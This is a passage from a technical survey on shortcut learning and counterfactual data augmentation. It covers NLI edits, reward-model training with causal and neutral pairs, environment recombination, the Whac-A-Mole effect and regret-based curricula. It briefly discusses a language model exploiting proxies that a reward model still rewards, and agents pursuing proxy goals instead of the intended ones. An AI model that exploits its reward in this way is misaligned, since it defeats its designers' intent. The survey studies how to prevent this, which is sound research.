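| Inserted words or short phrases | 79.3% | 67.8% | 55.0% | 69.8% |
| Replaced words | 68.6% | 79.7% | 66.0% | 61.8% |
| Replaced phrases | 76.4% | 77.1% | 66.8% | 70.2% |

Training on insertions helped with insertions but lowered accuracy on negation from 69.3% to 55.0%. Training on phrase replacements, the broadest type of edit, did little harm on any type of test. On a second dataset of yes-or-no questions, training on word replacements helped on every type of test. The danger therefore seems to come from narrow edits in particular, as the linear model predicts.

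When Joshi and He added types of edit one at a time while keeping the training set at 1,400 pairs, accuracy rose on MNLI, a separate collection of sentence pairs. Simply collecting more edits was less useful. Beyond about 2,000 examples, training on unedited data gave higher accuracy on MNLI than training on the same amount of edited data, probably because workers kept making the same few kinds of change.

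### Correlations that edits add

An edit can also create a new shortcut. Suppose editors turn 100 entailments (pairs whose hypothesis follows from the premise) into contradictions, 40 of them by adding "not" to the hypothesis. The new data contain 40 contradictions with "not" and no entailments with it, so the word becomes a reliable sign of contradiction.

Something like this happened in the crowdsourced language-inference data. Among pairs with "no", "not" or "n't" in the hypothesis, contradiction was already the most common label, and the edited pairs made it even more common. Joshi and He tested models on MNLI pairs whose hypothesis contained a negation but didn't contradict the premise. A model trained on the edited data was right 55.7% of the time, compared with 63.3% for one trained on the same amount of unedited data.

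The edits also strengthened the link between shared words and entailment, raising the share of entailments among pairs whose hypothesis took more than 90% of its words from the premise. In this case Joshi and He couldn't show that the edits made the models worse, because models trained on either kind of data scored below 10% on a test designed to expose the shortcut.

Designers should check the edited data for new correlations. They can count which words editors added for each label, or train a classifier to tell edited cases from originals. Kaushik and colleagues found that BERT could distinguish edited film reviews from originals 77% of the time. A model couldn't have used this difference alone to predict sentiment, because edited reviews were as often positive as negative, but it could have if editors had, for example, only turned positive reviews negative. Similarly, if the program that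 moves the cheese in a maze always puts it in a dead end, an agent could learn to search dead ends.

### Edits written by language models

In 2020, human edits were clearly better than automatic ones. Kaushik, Setlur and colleagues compared human edits with those from programs that rewrite positive text as negative and vice versa. BERT did 4.9 to 21.5% better on Amazon reviews when trained on the human edits. Language models have since become much better at writing, and researchers now use them to produce edits on a scale that would be expensive with people.

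*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (Román Jaimes, 2025) describes an automatic process for building counterfactual pairs from SNLI. A program first finds two-word phrases strongly associated with a label. For example, all 1,784 hypotheses containing "nobody is" had the label "contradiction". A language model then makes a small change to the premise so that a different label applies, without changing the hypothesis. If the hypothesis is that some boys are outside, the model might add to the premise that their trampoline is inside. Two language models check each edit, and the process keeps only the edits both accept, though some wrong labels may still get through.

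Each phrase appears in the paired data with two labels, one for the original premise and one for the edited premise, so "Nobody is" appears with a contradiction only half the time. Román Jaimes trained a small model on 14,631 such pairs and scored it by consistency, the share of pairs in which it labelled both versions correctly. A model that ignores the premise scores zero because it gives both versions the same label.

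Consistency rose from 63.5% to 81.0%, but training on the pairs alone reduced accuracy on ordinary SNLI examples from 89.4% to 84.1%. When Román Jaimes mixed in an equal number of ordinary examples, newly sampled for each training pass, accuracy was 88.4% and consistency was just as high. This supports keeping ordinary examples in the mixture.

The gain in consistency is harder to interpret, because the test pairs came from the same process as the training pairs. That process also never produces an edited pair with the third label, "neutral". If edited premises have a recognizable style, the model could use it to rule out "neutral", which would raise its score on this test. A test on human edits, or on a separate collection of sentence pairs, would show how much the model had learned beyond patterns specific to this process.

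Small edits may also be too similar to one another, as Joshi and He found with human editors. *CoBA* (Jin, Choi and colleagues, 2025) therefore allows larger changes. A language model breaks a text into short subject-verb-object statements. It changes the statements that determine the label, keeps those containing suspected shortcut words, and writes a new text from the result. The process can also reorder or drop other statements, so one original can produce several quite different texts.

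Jin and colleagues measure how much each of several classifiers relies on each word. They treat words that matter to most of the classifiers as evidence for the label, and words that matter to only a few as suspected shortcuts. They report that their method beat other kinds of data augmentation in most tests. However, if every classifier had learned the same shortcut, the method would treat it as real evidence, edit it along with the target, and leave the correlation intact.

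Classifiers can also help find edits that should leave the label unchanged. *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026) describes a procedure in which a program alters an image towards a different class. A person or another program then checks whether the feature that should determine the label has changed. The procedure discards the image if that feature has changed. If only irrelevant features have changed, it adds the image to the training data with its original label. The designer doesn't need a complete list of proxies, but the checker has to recognize the relevant feature reliably.

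### Pairs for reward models

Developers usually train language models with a reward model, a network that learns to score answers by training on people's comparisons of them. If people tended to prefer longer answers in those comparisons, the reward model may learn to reward length. The developers then have to repair the reward model itself, because the error is an artifact of its scoring.

*Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) describes Crome, a method that trains reward models on counterfactual pairs. A language model lists the qualities that should matter for a question, such as accuracy and relevance, then rewrites an answer to make one of them better or worse while changing as little else as possible. For example, the reward model should score the original above a copy with a factual error. These "causal" pairs teach the reward model to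 respond to quality.

A rewrite often changes other things too, since a clearer answer may also be longer. Crome therefore adds "neutral" pairs, made by placing two existing answers under an unrelated question. Neither answers the new question, so differences in accuracy no longer matter and the correct verdict is a tie. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the two scores, the reward model gives the first answer a probability $\sigma(\Delta) = 1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$ of being better. The training loss for a tie is

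$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\left[\log\sigma(\Delta) + \log\sigma(-\Delta)\right],$$

which is lowest when the scores are equal. A reward model that prefers the longer answer to an unrelated question pays a penalty, even though nobody told the system that length was a proxy.

Crome reached 87.8% accuracy on RewardBench, a set of comparisons covering chat, safety and reasoning, with a reward model based on Gemma-2-9B that compares two answers directly. Ordinary training reached 81.2%, and RRM, an earlier method that also adds artificial comparisons, reached 82.5%. The largest gain over RRM was in safety, from 74.7% to 87.1%. In some versions, Crome did worse than RRM on difficult chat questions, scoring 65.8% against 69.2% when the same base model scored each answer separately.

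reWordBench tests reliance on proxies more directly than RewardBench, because it changes the wording or format of the comparisons without changing which answer is better. The researchers reconstructed this benchmark because its creators hadn't yet released it. Crome was more accurate than RRM on 21 of the 23 kinds of change, and by up to 9.1 percentage points overall. In further comparisons, adding each kind of neutral pair gave better results than training on causal pairs alone, so edits that change quality don't seem to be enough by themselves.

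The ties apply only to answers that don't fit the question, so a reward model could learn to ignore length in those answers and still reward it in relevant ones. The results on reWordBench suggest that the training carries over at least partly to relevant answers. Srivastava and colleagues also used the reward model to choose the best of up to 32 answers, and it chose better ones than the alternatives did. Training a language model against it would be a harder test, because the language model could learn to exploit any proxy the reward model still rewarded.

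### Recombining an agent's experience

An agent's training data consist of transitions, each recording a situation, an action and the situation that followed. *Counterfactual Data Augmentation using Locally Factored Dynamics* (Pitis, Creager and Garg, 2020) creates new transitions from parts of recorded ones. In billiards, any ball can hit any other during a game, but two distant balls don't affect each other over a fraction of a second. Combining one ball's movement from one recording with a distant ball's movement from another therefore gives a transition that could have happened.

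The program finds which parts of each recorded transition affect one another. It then picks a part that is independent of the rest in two transitions and copies it from one into the other, including its movement and any action that controls it. It checks that the part is still independent there and discards the result if it isn't, for instance because a copied ball now touches another. It computes the new reward with a known reward function or one learned from the data. $n$ transitions with $m$ independent parts give up to $n^m$ combinations, so 100 transitions with three parts could give a million.

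This method could produce both kinds of edit in the maze with the cheese and the dish. Copying the dish's position from another recording changes a proxy without affecting the reward, while copying the cheese's position changes the target, so the program has to recompute the reward.

Pitis and colleagues recombined parts of recorded transitions to help agents learn from less data. In a version of Pong where the agent learned from 50,000 recorded transitions, adding an equal number of recombined ones raised its success rate from 22.8% to 66.6%. With 250,000 recorded transitions, the rate rose only from 78.2% to 85.0%. In two tasks with a simulated robot arm, recombination let agents learn about twice as fast. Recombination probably also reduces reliance on proxies, since it separates parts that used to occur together, but these experiments didn't measure that.

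The method can break only some proxies because it requires independence. An opponent's paddle that constantly follows the ball doesn't strictly qualify, because its next movement depends on where the ball is. Moments of contact, such as a gripper holding an object, also produce fewer new transitions, so they are underrepresented in the recombined data.

*RoCoDA* (2024) applies a similar idea to demonstrations of robot tasks. It divides a task into stages and identifies the objects that matter at each stage. It then varies the rest of the scene and keeps the demonstrated action, so the edit changes possible proxies but not the label. A designer with a good simulator can more simply edit the level and let the agent play it. Recombining recorded demonstrations is more useful when they come from real robots and repeating the task would be slow or expensive.

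## When several proxies are present at once

Most training data contain several proxies, and designers tend to find them one at a time. Removing the first can increase the errors that the others cause. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) names this problem after the arcade game in which a new mole pops up whenever the player hits one.

### Cars in the wrong surroundings

To study two shortcuts at once, Li and colleagues built UrbanCars, a dataset of composite pictures. A classifier has to tell city cars, such as sedans and hatchbacks, from country cars, such as trucks and vans. Each picture also has a background and an object to the right of the car. In training, 95% of the city cars had a city background, such as an alley, and 95% had a city object, such as a stop sign. Country cars had country backgrounds, such as a forest road, and country objects, such as a cow,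 equally often. Within each kind of car, the researchers chose the background and object independently of each other, so both matched the car in about 90% of the training pictures and neither did in 0.25%, or 20 of the 8,000.

Ordinary training gave 97.6% accuracy on pictures with the same mix as the training set. Accuracy fell by 15.3 points when only the background didn't match the car, by 11.2 points when only the object didn't, and by 69.2 points when neither did. The last drop is far larger than the other two combined. When only one shortcut didn't match the car, the other largely made up for it.

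The researchers then tried methods that use labels for the shortcuts, including group DRO, which focuses on the worst group. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy each kind of mismatch cost:

| Training | Background mismatched | Object mismatched | Both mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
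| Group DRO, both sets of labels | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |

With background labels alone, a mismatched background reduced accuracy only slightly, but a mismatched object reduced it by more than twice as much as before. Object labels had the opposite effect. Three other methods showed the same pattern with either set of labels. Removing one shortcut therefore reduced accuracy in cases the classifier had mostly got right. However, on cars with both mismatches, where the classifier had been worst, accuracy rose in all eight experiments, from about 29% to between 31% and 70%.

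Using both sets of labels avoided this trade-off but lowered accuracy on the ordinary mix, to 91.6% with group DRO and to 71.1% with a method that discards pictures until every combination of car, background and object is equally common. The rarest combinations have about 10 pictures each, so balancing all eight leaves about 80 of the 8,000 pictures.

Li and colleagues also found an unplanned shortcut in ImageNet, where many training photographs of cartons carry a watermark in Chinese characters. Adding a similar watermark to every test photograph lowered a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. They also tested a network trained on the repainted photographs that Geirhos and colleagues had used to make texture unrelated to the label. The watermark raised this network's accuracy on cartons by 52 points, compared with 40 for the standard network, which suggests that it relied on the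 watermark more. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from UrbanCars, because the test set has only 50 photographs of cartons, so the difference comes to six pictures, and because the watermark lowered this network's accuracy across all classes less than it lowered the standard network's.

The paper's remedy is to train a separate last layer on each kind of edit. Another classifier estimates which kind of change a picture shows and weights the layers' outputs accordingly. On UrbanCars, this reduced the three drops in accuracy to 2.1, 2.7 and 5.9 percentage points while keeping accuracy on the ordinary mix at 96.7%. The method needs no shortcut labels for individual pictures, but the designer has to know every shortcut and have a way to edit it.

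### Adding up the cues

Li and colleagues left a theory of the effect to others, and Alavi (2026) proposes one in *Peel, Don't Whack*. The single-author preprint does not appear to have been peer reviewed, and Alavi used AI tools to develop the theory, draft the proofs and run the experiments. The central result, at least, is simple enough to check by hand.

Suppose a classifier has several cues, one of which is the target. If a cue agrees with the label in a share $p$ of the training cases, its weight is

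$$s = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

A cue that is right half the time has a weight of 0, and the weight grows as the cue becomes more reliable. If the cues are independent given the label, a linear classifier trained on unlimited data adds up their weights, counting each one toward the label its cue indicates.

A shortcut is covered if edits make it random in every training case. Its weight then falls to 0, while the other weights stay the same. Provided that the target itself points to the correct label, the classifier gets a case right when

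$$s_{\text{target}} + \sum_{\text{agreeing}} s_j > \sum_{\text{disagreeing}} s_j,$$

where the sums run over the uncovered shortcuts that agree or disagree with the label.

For example, let the target agree with the label in 85% of training cases, one shortcut in 90% and another in 80%. The target might fall short of 100% because some pictures are too blurred to show it. The weights are then 1.73 for the target, 2.20 for the stronger shortcut and 1.39 for the weaker one. The table shows the left side of the inequality minus the right, so the classifier is correct wherever the number is positive:

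| Shortcuts that disagree | None covered | Only weaker covered | Only stronger covered | Both covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 5.32 | 3.93 | 3.12 | 1.73 |
| Weaker | 2.55 | 3.93 | 0.35 | 1.73 |
| Stronger | 0.92 | −0.46 | 3.12 | 1.73 |
| Both | −1.85 | −0.46 | 0.35 | 1.73 |

Without any edits, the classifier fails only when both shortcuts disagree with the label. Covering only the weaker shortcut makes the classifier also fail when just the stronger one disagrees, because the target outweighs the stronger shortcut only in combination with the weaker one. Covering only the stronger shortcut lets the classifier handle every group correctly.

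Li and colleagues describe the effect as amplified reliance on the remaining shortcut. In Alavi's model, errors rise even though the model relies no more on the stronger shortcut, whose weight stays at 2.20. The accuracy figures for UrbanCars can't show whether the networks came to rely more on the other shortcut or only lost the support of the one that training removed.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) also warn in *MiMu* that removing a shortcut without knowing which shortcuts are strong may make a model rely more on the strong ones. They inferred this from networks trained on photographs with different combinations of backgrounds and watermarks. Changing the backgrounds after training harmed the networks' performance more than changing the watermarks.

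In Alavi's model, covering another shortcut never makes the worst group worse, even when it causes errors in other groups. All groups are correct once the target's weight exceeds the combined weight of the uncovered shortcuts. Covering the strongest shortcuts first achieves this with the fewest kinds of edit.

The repair lowers accuracy on ordinary cases. In the example, the unedited classifier gets 94.1% of cases right on the training mix, because the shortcuts help when the target is misleading. Covering the stronger shortcut reduces this to 85%, the reliability of the target alone, because the weaker shortcut keeps its weight but cannot change any answer on its own.

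In simulations, the rule agreed with the trained classifier in more than 99% of groups. But when only half the training cases were edited, the covered shortcuts kept some weight, and only 35% of the predicted losses occurred. The formula also fails if a cue is always right in training, because the cue's weight would be infinite. For that case, Alavi derives the same additive rule but replaces each weight with the square of the cue's signal strength. Signal strength has a similar role in the formula of Hermann and colleagues.

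### Edits that damage the target

A program that repaints the background of a bird picture may also paint over the bird. If the picture keeps its label and passes the checks, the classifier learns from it to give the bird too little weight. Such edits change the target without changing the label, whereas Joshi and He's narrow edits left out part of the target.

Let $\delta$ be the share of accepted edits that reverse the target in this way. They lower the share of training cases in which the target agrees with the label from $p$ to $p(1-\delta) + (1-p)\delta$. The classifier keeps every group correct only while the target still outweighs the uncovered shortcuts, which requires

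$$\delta < \frac{p - q}{2p - 1}.$$

Here $q$ is the combined reliability of the uncovered shortcuts, found by adding their weights and converting the total back into a probability. When only one shortcut is uncovered, $q$ is that shortcut's reliability, and when every shortcut is covered, $q$ is 0.5.

If the edits in the example cover only the stronger shortcut, the limit is $(0.85 - 0.80)/0.70$, or about 7%, because at that point the damaged edits have made the target no more reliable than the remaining shortcut. If they cover both shortcuts, the limit is 50%, because no other cue competes with the target. Covering more shortcuts therefore lets the designer use less accurate edits, as long as the extra kinds of edit do not cause more damage.

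The limit can be much lower for a classifier that fits every training case exactly. If an uncovered shortcut agrees with the label throughout the training set, a single damaged edit shows the wrong target next to the right shortcut, and the classifier can fit that edit by relying on the shortcut. In one of Alavi's simulations, one damaged edit among 1,000 cases reduced worst-group accuracy to zero. A single genuine case in which the shortcut disagrees with the label would restore some weight to the target. Weight decay, which discourages large weights, also restored some tolerance for damaged edits.

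### Cats, dogs and watermarked birds

Alavi tested the theory on small pictures of cats and dogs with four artificial shortcuts: a patch in the corner, a colour tint, a border and faint stripes. Each shortcut agreed with the label 95% of the time. A network trained from scratch correctly classified 99.2% of pictures with the same mix of shortcuts, but none when all four pointed to the wrong animal.

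Labels for the shortcuts would help only to a limited extent here. With 8,000 training pictures and four independent shortcuts, the expected number of pictures in which all four disagree with the label is 0.05, compared with 20 in UrbanCars, which has two shortcuts of the same strength. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of only 34.4%. Covering all four shortcuts with edits raised it to 70.9%.

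At the same time, accuracy on the ordinary mix fell to 73%, about what the network could achieve from the animals alone. Accuracy within the groups also changed much as the theory predicts. It dropped by an average of 32.7 points when a newly covered shortcut had agreed with the label and an uncovered one still disagreed.

One prediction was that covering a further shortcut would not affect groups in which every disagreeing shortcut was already covered, but these groups lost 8.5 points. The network often couldn't recognize the animal and had relied on the shortcuts that agreed with the label to answer correctly. The simple rule doesn't account for such cases because it assumes that the target points to the correct label.

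Another test added a watermark to Waterbirds and used a network pretrained on a large collection of photographs. The background matched the kind of bird in 95% of training pictures, and the watermark matched it in 90%. In the worst group, where neither cue matched the bird, accuracy was 66.5% after ordinary training, 85.8% with the watermark covered, 93.4% with the background covered and 98.2% with both covered. Covering the background, the stronger cue, helped more than covering the watermark, as the theory predicts.

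A small Whac-A-Mole effect appeared here too. Covering the watermark lowered accuracy from 91.9% to 86.2% on pictures where only the background was misleading, and covering the background lowered it from 97.3% to 93.5% on pictures where only the watermark was misleading. Full coverage reduced accuracy on the ordinary mix by less than half a point, because the network could recognize the birds well without either cue.

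Damaged edits reduced accuracy more than Alavi had predicted. With only the background covered, worst-group accuracy dropped from 93.4% to 63.4% when 5% of the edits pasted in the wrong kind of bird. Alavi had predicted a limit of 10%. Allowing for the smaller number of water birds in the data lowers the limit to 3%, which fits the results, but Alavi worked out this correction after seeing them. For the cats and dogs, accuracy declined gradually as the share of damaged edits rose, without the sharp threshold that the theory predicts.

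In a further experiment, Alavi tested whether covering some shortcuts teaches a network to ignore shortcuts in general. The cats and dogs had eight shortcuts, of which four were covered. Average accuracy fell from 89.7% to 47.3% in the 15 groups where only uncovered shortcuts disagreed with the label. It dropped significantly in 11 of the groups and rose in none. The network had lost the covered shortcuts that used to offset the others, without learning to rely more on the animals themselves.

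The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) points out that standard tests of such methods confirm only that a model avoids the shortcuts researchers already know about. A model could pass these tests while relying on other shortcuts.

### Propose, edit, audit, retrain

Alavi turns the theory into a procedure called PEEL. It starts with an ordinary trained classifier and a list of candidate edits, such as replacing the background or removing a watermark. A program applies each edit to pictures held back from training and measures how much the edit shifts the classifier's score for one label relative to the other. It compares this shift with the effect of changes that shouldn't matter, such as a slight crop.

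The procedure audits about 50 examples of each kind of edit that moves the score more than the harmless changes do. It drops a kind of edit if the share that damages the target could plausibly exceed 15%, then retrains the classifier on pictures altered by the remaining edits. It repeats this process until no candidate moves the score more than the harmless changes do.

The procedure measures the score because reversing one shortcut can lower the score without changing the answer. Suppose the target contributes 1 to the score and each of two shortcuts contributes 0.8. When all three agree, the total is 2.6. Reversing either shortcut alone lowers it to 1, which leaves the answer the same, but reversing both lowers it to −0.6, which changes the answer. In the experiment with eight shortcuts, a version that checked only for changed answers found none of them in three of five runs, while the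 version that measured scores found all eight in every run.

On Waterbirds with the watermark, PEEL first selected the background, the watermark and a trap that Alavi had included, an edit that replaced the bird with one of the other kind. The audit removed the trap, and the final worst-group accuracy was 98.2%, compared with 85.6% without the audit. These conditions were favourable because the experimenter had assembled the pictures from separate layers and could change the background exactly, and because the audit could use the known contents of each picture instead of human judgment.

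PEEL also produces a certificate, an upper limit on the classifier's error under the kinds of change it has covered. Leaving out allowances for sampling error, the limit is

$$\text{ordinary error} + \max_t \frac{c_t}{1-\bar\delta_t},$$

where $c_t$ is the share of answers that edits of type $t$ change, and $\bar\delta_t$ is the audit's upper limit on the share that damage the target. If the ordinary error is 2%, the edits change 3% of answers, and an audit of 50 finds no damage, then $\bar\delta_t$ is about 5.8% and the certified error is about 5.2%.

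With the allowances included, the limits held in the tests but were loose. For the birds, they were between 7.8% and 8.9%, while the measured errors were below 2%. The guarantee assumes that the accepted edits are a fair sample of the possible cases, and they aren't if the checker tends to reject the edits that confuse the classifier. It covers only one edit at a time, and only the shortcuts on the list. The certificate therefore can't replace a test on pictures in which several shortcuts disagree with the label at once.

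### Finding proxies from a model's mistakes

The procedure still needs candidate edits. A model's mistakes are a promising source of them, because a classifier that relies on a shortcut tends to be wrong where the shortcut is misleading.

An older method, Just Train Twice, trains a network briefly, then gives the examples it got wrong more weight in a second round of training. Li and colleagues found that its effect on UrbanCars depended on when the first round stopped. After one pass through the data, the network's predictions matched the background 83% of the time and the object 61%. After two passes, both figures were about 71%. Stopping after one pass reduced the drop in accuracy for mismatched backgrounds but increased it for mismatched objects. Stopping after two did the reverse. A network's mistakes mainly reveal the shortcuts it is using when they are recorded.

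Alavi's extension of PEEL is meant to identify the shortcuts behind a classifier's mistakes. It compares pictures that the classifier gets wrong or is unsure about with the training pictures that it classifies correctly and most confidently. On Waterbirds, 93% of the land birds in the first group had a water background, while none in the second group did.

One AI model writes captions for both sets of pictures, and another measures how strongly each picture shows concepts such as "sea" or "forest". A language model combines the differences between the sets into hypotheses about the setting and discards any about the object itself. The program then tests each hypothesis by editing pictures. If a forest makes the classifier favour land birds, removing the forest should lower the score for "land bird", and adding one to a difficult picture should raise it.

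The original version of this test was too lenient. The two sets of pictures started with extreme scores, so almost any large edit moved them in the expected direction. The test even confirmed 10 of 30 dummy edits, such as replacing one land background with another. After the results were known, Alavi compared each edit with a dummy edit of the same kind, which eliminated the false confirmations without changing the final list of edits.

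The table shows worst-group accuracy with exact edits, which the experimenter had for three datasets, and with edits made by AI image tools. Spawrious is a collection of dog pictures in which breed correlates with location.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Exact edits | Generated edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds with watermark | 66.5% | 98.0% | 78.9% |
| Waterbirds | 74.1% | 93.5% | 80.0% |
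| UrbanCars | 20.0% | 94.1% | 72.0% |
| CelebA | 44.8% | not available | 42.8% |
| Spawrious, one-to-one version | 55.1% | not available | 73.2% |
| Spawrious, many-to-many version | 34.1% | not available | 46.5% |

The results with exact edits show that the process can identify which known shortcut explains the mistakes, but not that it can produce a new edit. The language model only had to choose from a short list made for these datasets.

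Generated edits were much less effective. In the datasets where the experimenter could check, the edits damaged the object in at most 0.3% of the training pictures, but only 14% to 43% of the accepted test edits changed the background to the other kind. No image tool could reliably add or remove the watermark. On CelebA, where the shortcut is gender, the process discarded nearly all its hypotheses and did slightly worse than ordinary training. A competing method that retrains the last layer without editing pictures did better on Waterbirds, UrbanCars and CelebA.

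Using a neural network to generate the edits worked even less well. Alavi trained an adversary to make edits that changed the classifier's answers, and used CLIP, a model that matches images to text, to check that the object was still recognizable. The adversary learned to paint over the object, because that was the easiest way to fool the classifier when it was free to change anything. CLIP accepted 79% to 92% of the edits that destroyed the object. A perfect checker stopped the damage, but the adversary then found almost no useful edits. The method never improved on ordinary training by more than the variation between runs.

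Searching a model's mistakes for shortcuts also had little success with text. Alavi trained a language model to judge whether one sentence implies another and tested it on pairs that share most of their words. Accuracy was 59.0% after ordinary training, 62.8% with rewrites chosen from the model's mistakes, and 64.7% with all 12 available kinds of rewrite. The search found differences in style but never the shortcut of relying on shared words. A method given that shortcut in advance reached 69.8%, so a good list of suspected proxies helped more than the automatic search.

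### How much balancing is too much

All these methods remove selected correlations. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) doubt that balancing a dataset can remove every shortcut. They argue that too little balancing leaves correlations for a model to exploit, while too much removes what the model is supposed to learn.

Their example of too little balancing has four training phrases. "Very good" and "not bad" are positive, while "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, so no word predicts the label by itself. But a model can still memorize the word pairs. It will then label "not very good" positive because the phrase contains "very good", and it will have no basis for labeling "good" on its own. The eight-level design for CoinRun has a similar problem, since the three cues together revealed the coin's position even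 though no single cue did.

Balancing pairs of words as well as single words can leave nothing to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky show this with a task that has two inputs, each 0 or 1, in which the label is 1 if exactly one input is 1. Neither input predicts the label by itself, but the pair determines it. Balancing the pairs would mean adding every case again with the opposite label, so the inputs would no longer predict the label at all. The same happens in any collection of texts if the designer balances every combination of words up to the length of the longest text.

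They leave open whether some point between these extremes removes every shortcut but still lets the model learn the task. Under Alavi's model, a designer may not need to find one. In the worked example, covering the stronger shortcut is enough, because the weaker one can't change an answer even though it still agrees with the label 80% of the time. On Waterbirds with the watermark, covering only the background likewise raised worst-group accuracy to 93.4%.

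Alavi assumes that the target is a separate cue that good edits leave unchanged, whereas Schwartz and Stanovsky consider balancing every feature without deciding which ones make up the target. In the task with two inputs, a designer who knows that the pair is the target would balance only the single inputs, which does no harm. Separating the target from other features is harder in ordinary language, because the meaning of a review depends on combinations such as "not good".

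Schwartz and Stanovsky also argue that some of these correlations are worth keeping. Asked who the president of the United States is, a model should name the current one unless the context points to another year or a television series. A dataset balanced to make every answer equally likely would remove this default. Alavi's experiments also support the idea that removing correlations can discard useful evidence. Performance on ordinary pictures fell by about 26 points for the cats and dogs, which the network could barely recognize, but by less than half a point for the birds.

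Partial coverage is therefore most attractive when the network detects the target reliably and the designer has covered the strongest proxies. The designer can't confirm that partial coverage is enough by adding up the listed proxies, because unlisted ones also count towards the total. In the experiment with eight shortcuts, covering four left worst-group accuracy at zero.

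## Letting an adversary search for distinguishing cases

Designers who vary features, edit cases or cover shortcuts generally have to know what the proxies are. An adversarial search can work without that knowledge, because a skilled agent that follows a proxy has high regret only where the proxy and the target diverge. A search for high-regret levels should therefore find ones that distinguish the two.

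Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 999 mazes out of 1,000, and a mouse has learned to run to the corner. Its regret is close to zero in those 999 mazes and high in the other. Random sampling gives the mouse that maze only once in a thousand episodes, whereas a search for high regret keeps training the mouse there until it finds the cheese. Its regret in that maze then drops, and the search moves on to the mazes where its regret is now highest.

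Dennis, Jaques and colleagues developed this approach in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020) to make agents more skilful in unfamiliar levels. The designer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as wall positions, and a program chooses their values to suit the agent's current ability. In 2025, Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested whether such methods also prevent goal misgeneralization.

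A search for low returns would be simpler, but it tends to find levels that no agent can finish, such as mazes where walls surround the cheese. Regret is zero in these levels because even the best agent gets nothing. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried this search in the game where the cheese is usually in the corner. Unsolvable mazes made up around 80% of the levels collected in most training conditions, compared with about 18% of the generator's ordinary mazes, and the resulting agents did badly even in ordinary mazes. Alavi's image-editing adversary had a similar flaw, since it could change the classifier's answer by painting over the object.

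### Three search methods

PAIRED, the method that Dennis and colleagues introduced, trains three networks together. One network, the adversary, sets the parameters of a level. Two agents, the protagonist and the antagonist, then play the level several times each. The protagonist is the agent that the designer wants to train, and its estimated regret is

$$\max_{\tau^A} U(\tau^A) - \mathbb{E}_{\tau^P}\left[U(\tau^P)\right],$$

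the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return. Here $U$ is the return from one episode, and $\tau^A$ and $\tau^P$ are the episodes that the antagonist and the protagonist played. Training adjusts the adversary and the antagonist to increase this number, and the protagonist to reduce it. The adversary scores nothing for an unsolvable level, where both agents fail, or for an easy one, where both succeed. It scores most for a level that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't.

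This estimate fails if both agents have learned the same proxy. If both run to the corner and miss the cheese, the difference between their scores is zero, just as in an unsolvable maze. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) describes more general weaknesses of PAIRED. In a car-racing game, PAIRED's adversary often produced simple tracks that happened to suit the antagonist. The adversary also adapts slowly, because it must learn to design different levels as the agents improve.

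Prioritized level replay draws levels from a random generator instead of using a network to design them. It scores the levels and stores the highest-scoring ones in a buffer. In each round, the program either tries new levels or replays stored ones, favoring those with higher scores. The original version scored a level by the size of the critic's prediction errors and trained the agent on both new and stored levels. Jiang and colleagues proposed a robust version that scores levels by estimated regret and trains the agent only on replayed levels. The agent still plays new levels, but only so the program can score them.

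Jiang and colleagues show why it can help to discard this training data. Suppose a share $p$ of the training levels comes from a teacher that maximizes regret, and the rest are random. At equilibrium, where neither the agent nor the teacher can do better by changing its own strategy, the agent's worst-case regret exceeds the lowest achievable value by at most

$$2(B^+ - B^-)(1-p),$$

where $B^+$ and $B^-$ are the highest and lowest possible returns. If returns range from 0 to 1 and $p$ is 0.9, the agent could have 0.2 more regret than necessary. If $p$ is 0.5, the limit is 1, which guarantees nothing. Training only on replayed levels makes $p$ equal to 1, so the extra regret disappears. It also helps with proxies, because most random levels reward an agent for following them.

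ACCEL, the method in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022), adds editing to replay. After the agent has trained on a stored level, the program makes small random changes to it, such as adding or removing walls. The agent plays the edited level, and the program stores it if its estimated regret is high enough. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) compares ACCEL, which trains a single general agent, with POET, an earlier system that evolved levels to train a population of specialized agents.

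| Method | Where new levels come from | What the program stores | What the agent trains on |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | A network that learns to design them | Nothing | Every new level |
| Robust prioritized level replay | A random generator | Levels with high estimated regret | Stored levels |
| ACCEL | A random generator and edits to stored levels | Levels with high estimated regret | Stored levels |

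### Estimating regret

All three methods require knowing how well the best possible agent would do in a level. In a small maze, a program can calculate this from the shortest path to the cheese. In most environments, designers have to estimate it, and some estimates are poor at detecting proxies.

Jiang and colleagues describe two estimates that rely on the critic. Positive value loss averages how much better outcomes were than the critic predicted, counting worse outcomes as zero. Maximum Monte Carlo, or MaxMC, takes the highest return the agent has achieved in the level and subtracts the critic's predictions. Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a variant that subtracts the agent's current average return instead.

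A CoinRun level with the coin 50 steps behind the starting point shows how these estimates can go wrong. The best possible return there is about 6 points. Suppose the agent runs right and gets nothing, while its critic predicts 8 points because it has learned to expect a reward at the end wall. The estimated regret then depends on whether some agent has already collected the coin by the shortest route:

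| Estimate | Coin collected before | Coin never collected |
|---|---|---|
| Exact regret | 6 | 6 |
| Antagonist's best return minus the agent's average | 6 | 0 |
| Highest return so far minus the agent's average | 6 | 0 |
| Highest return so far minus the critic's prediction | −2 | −8 |

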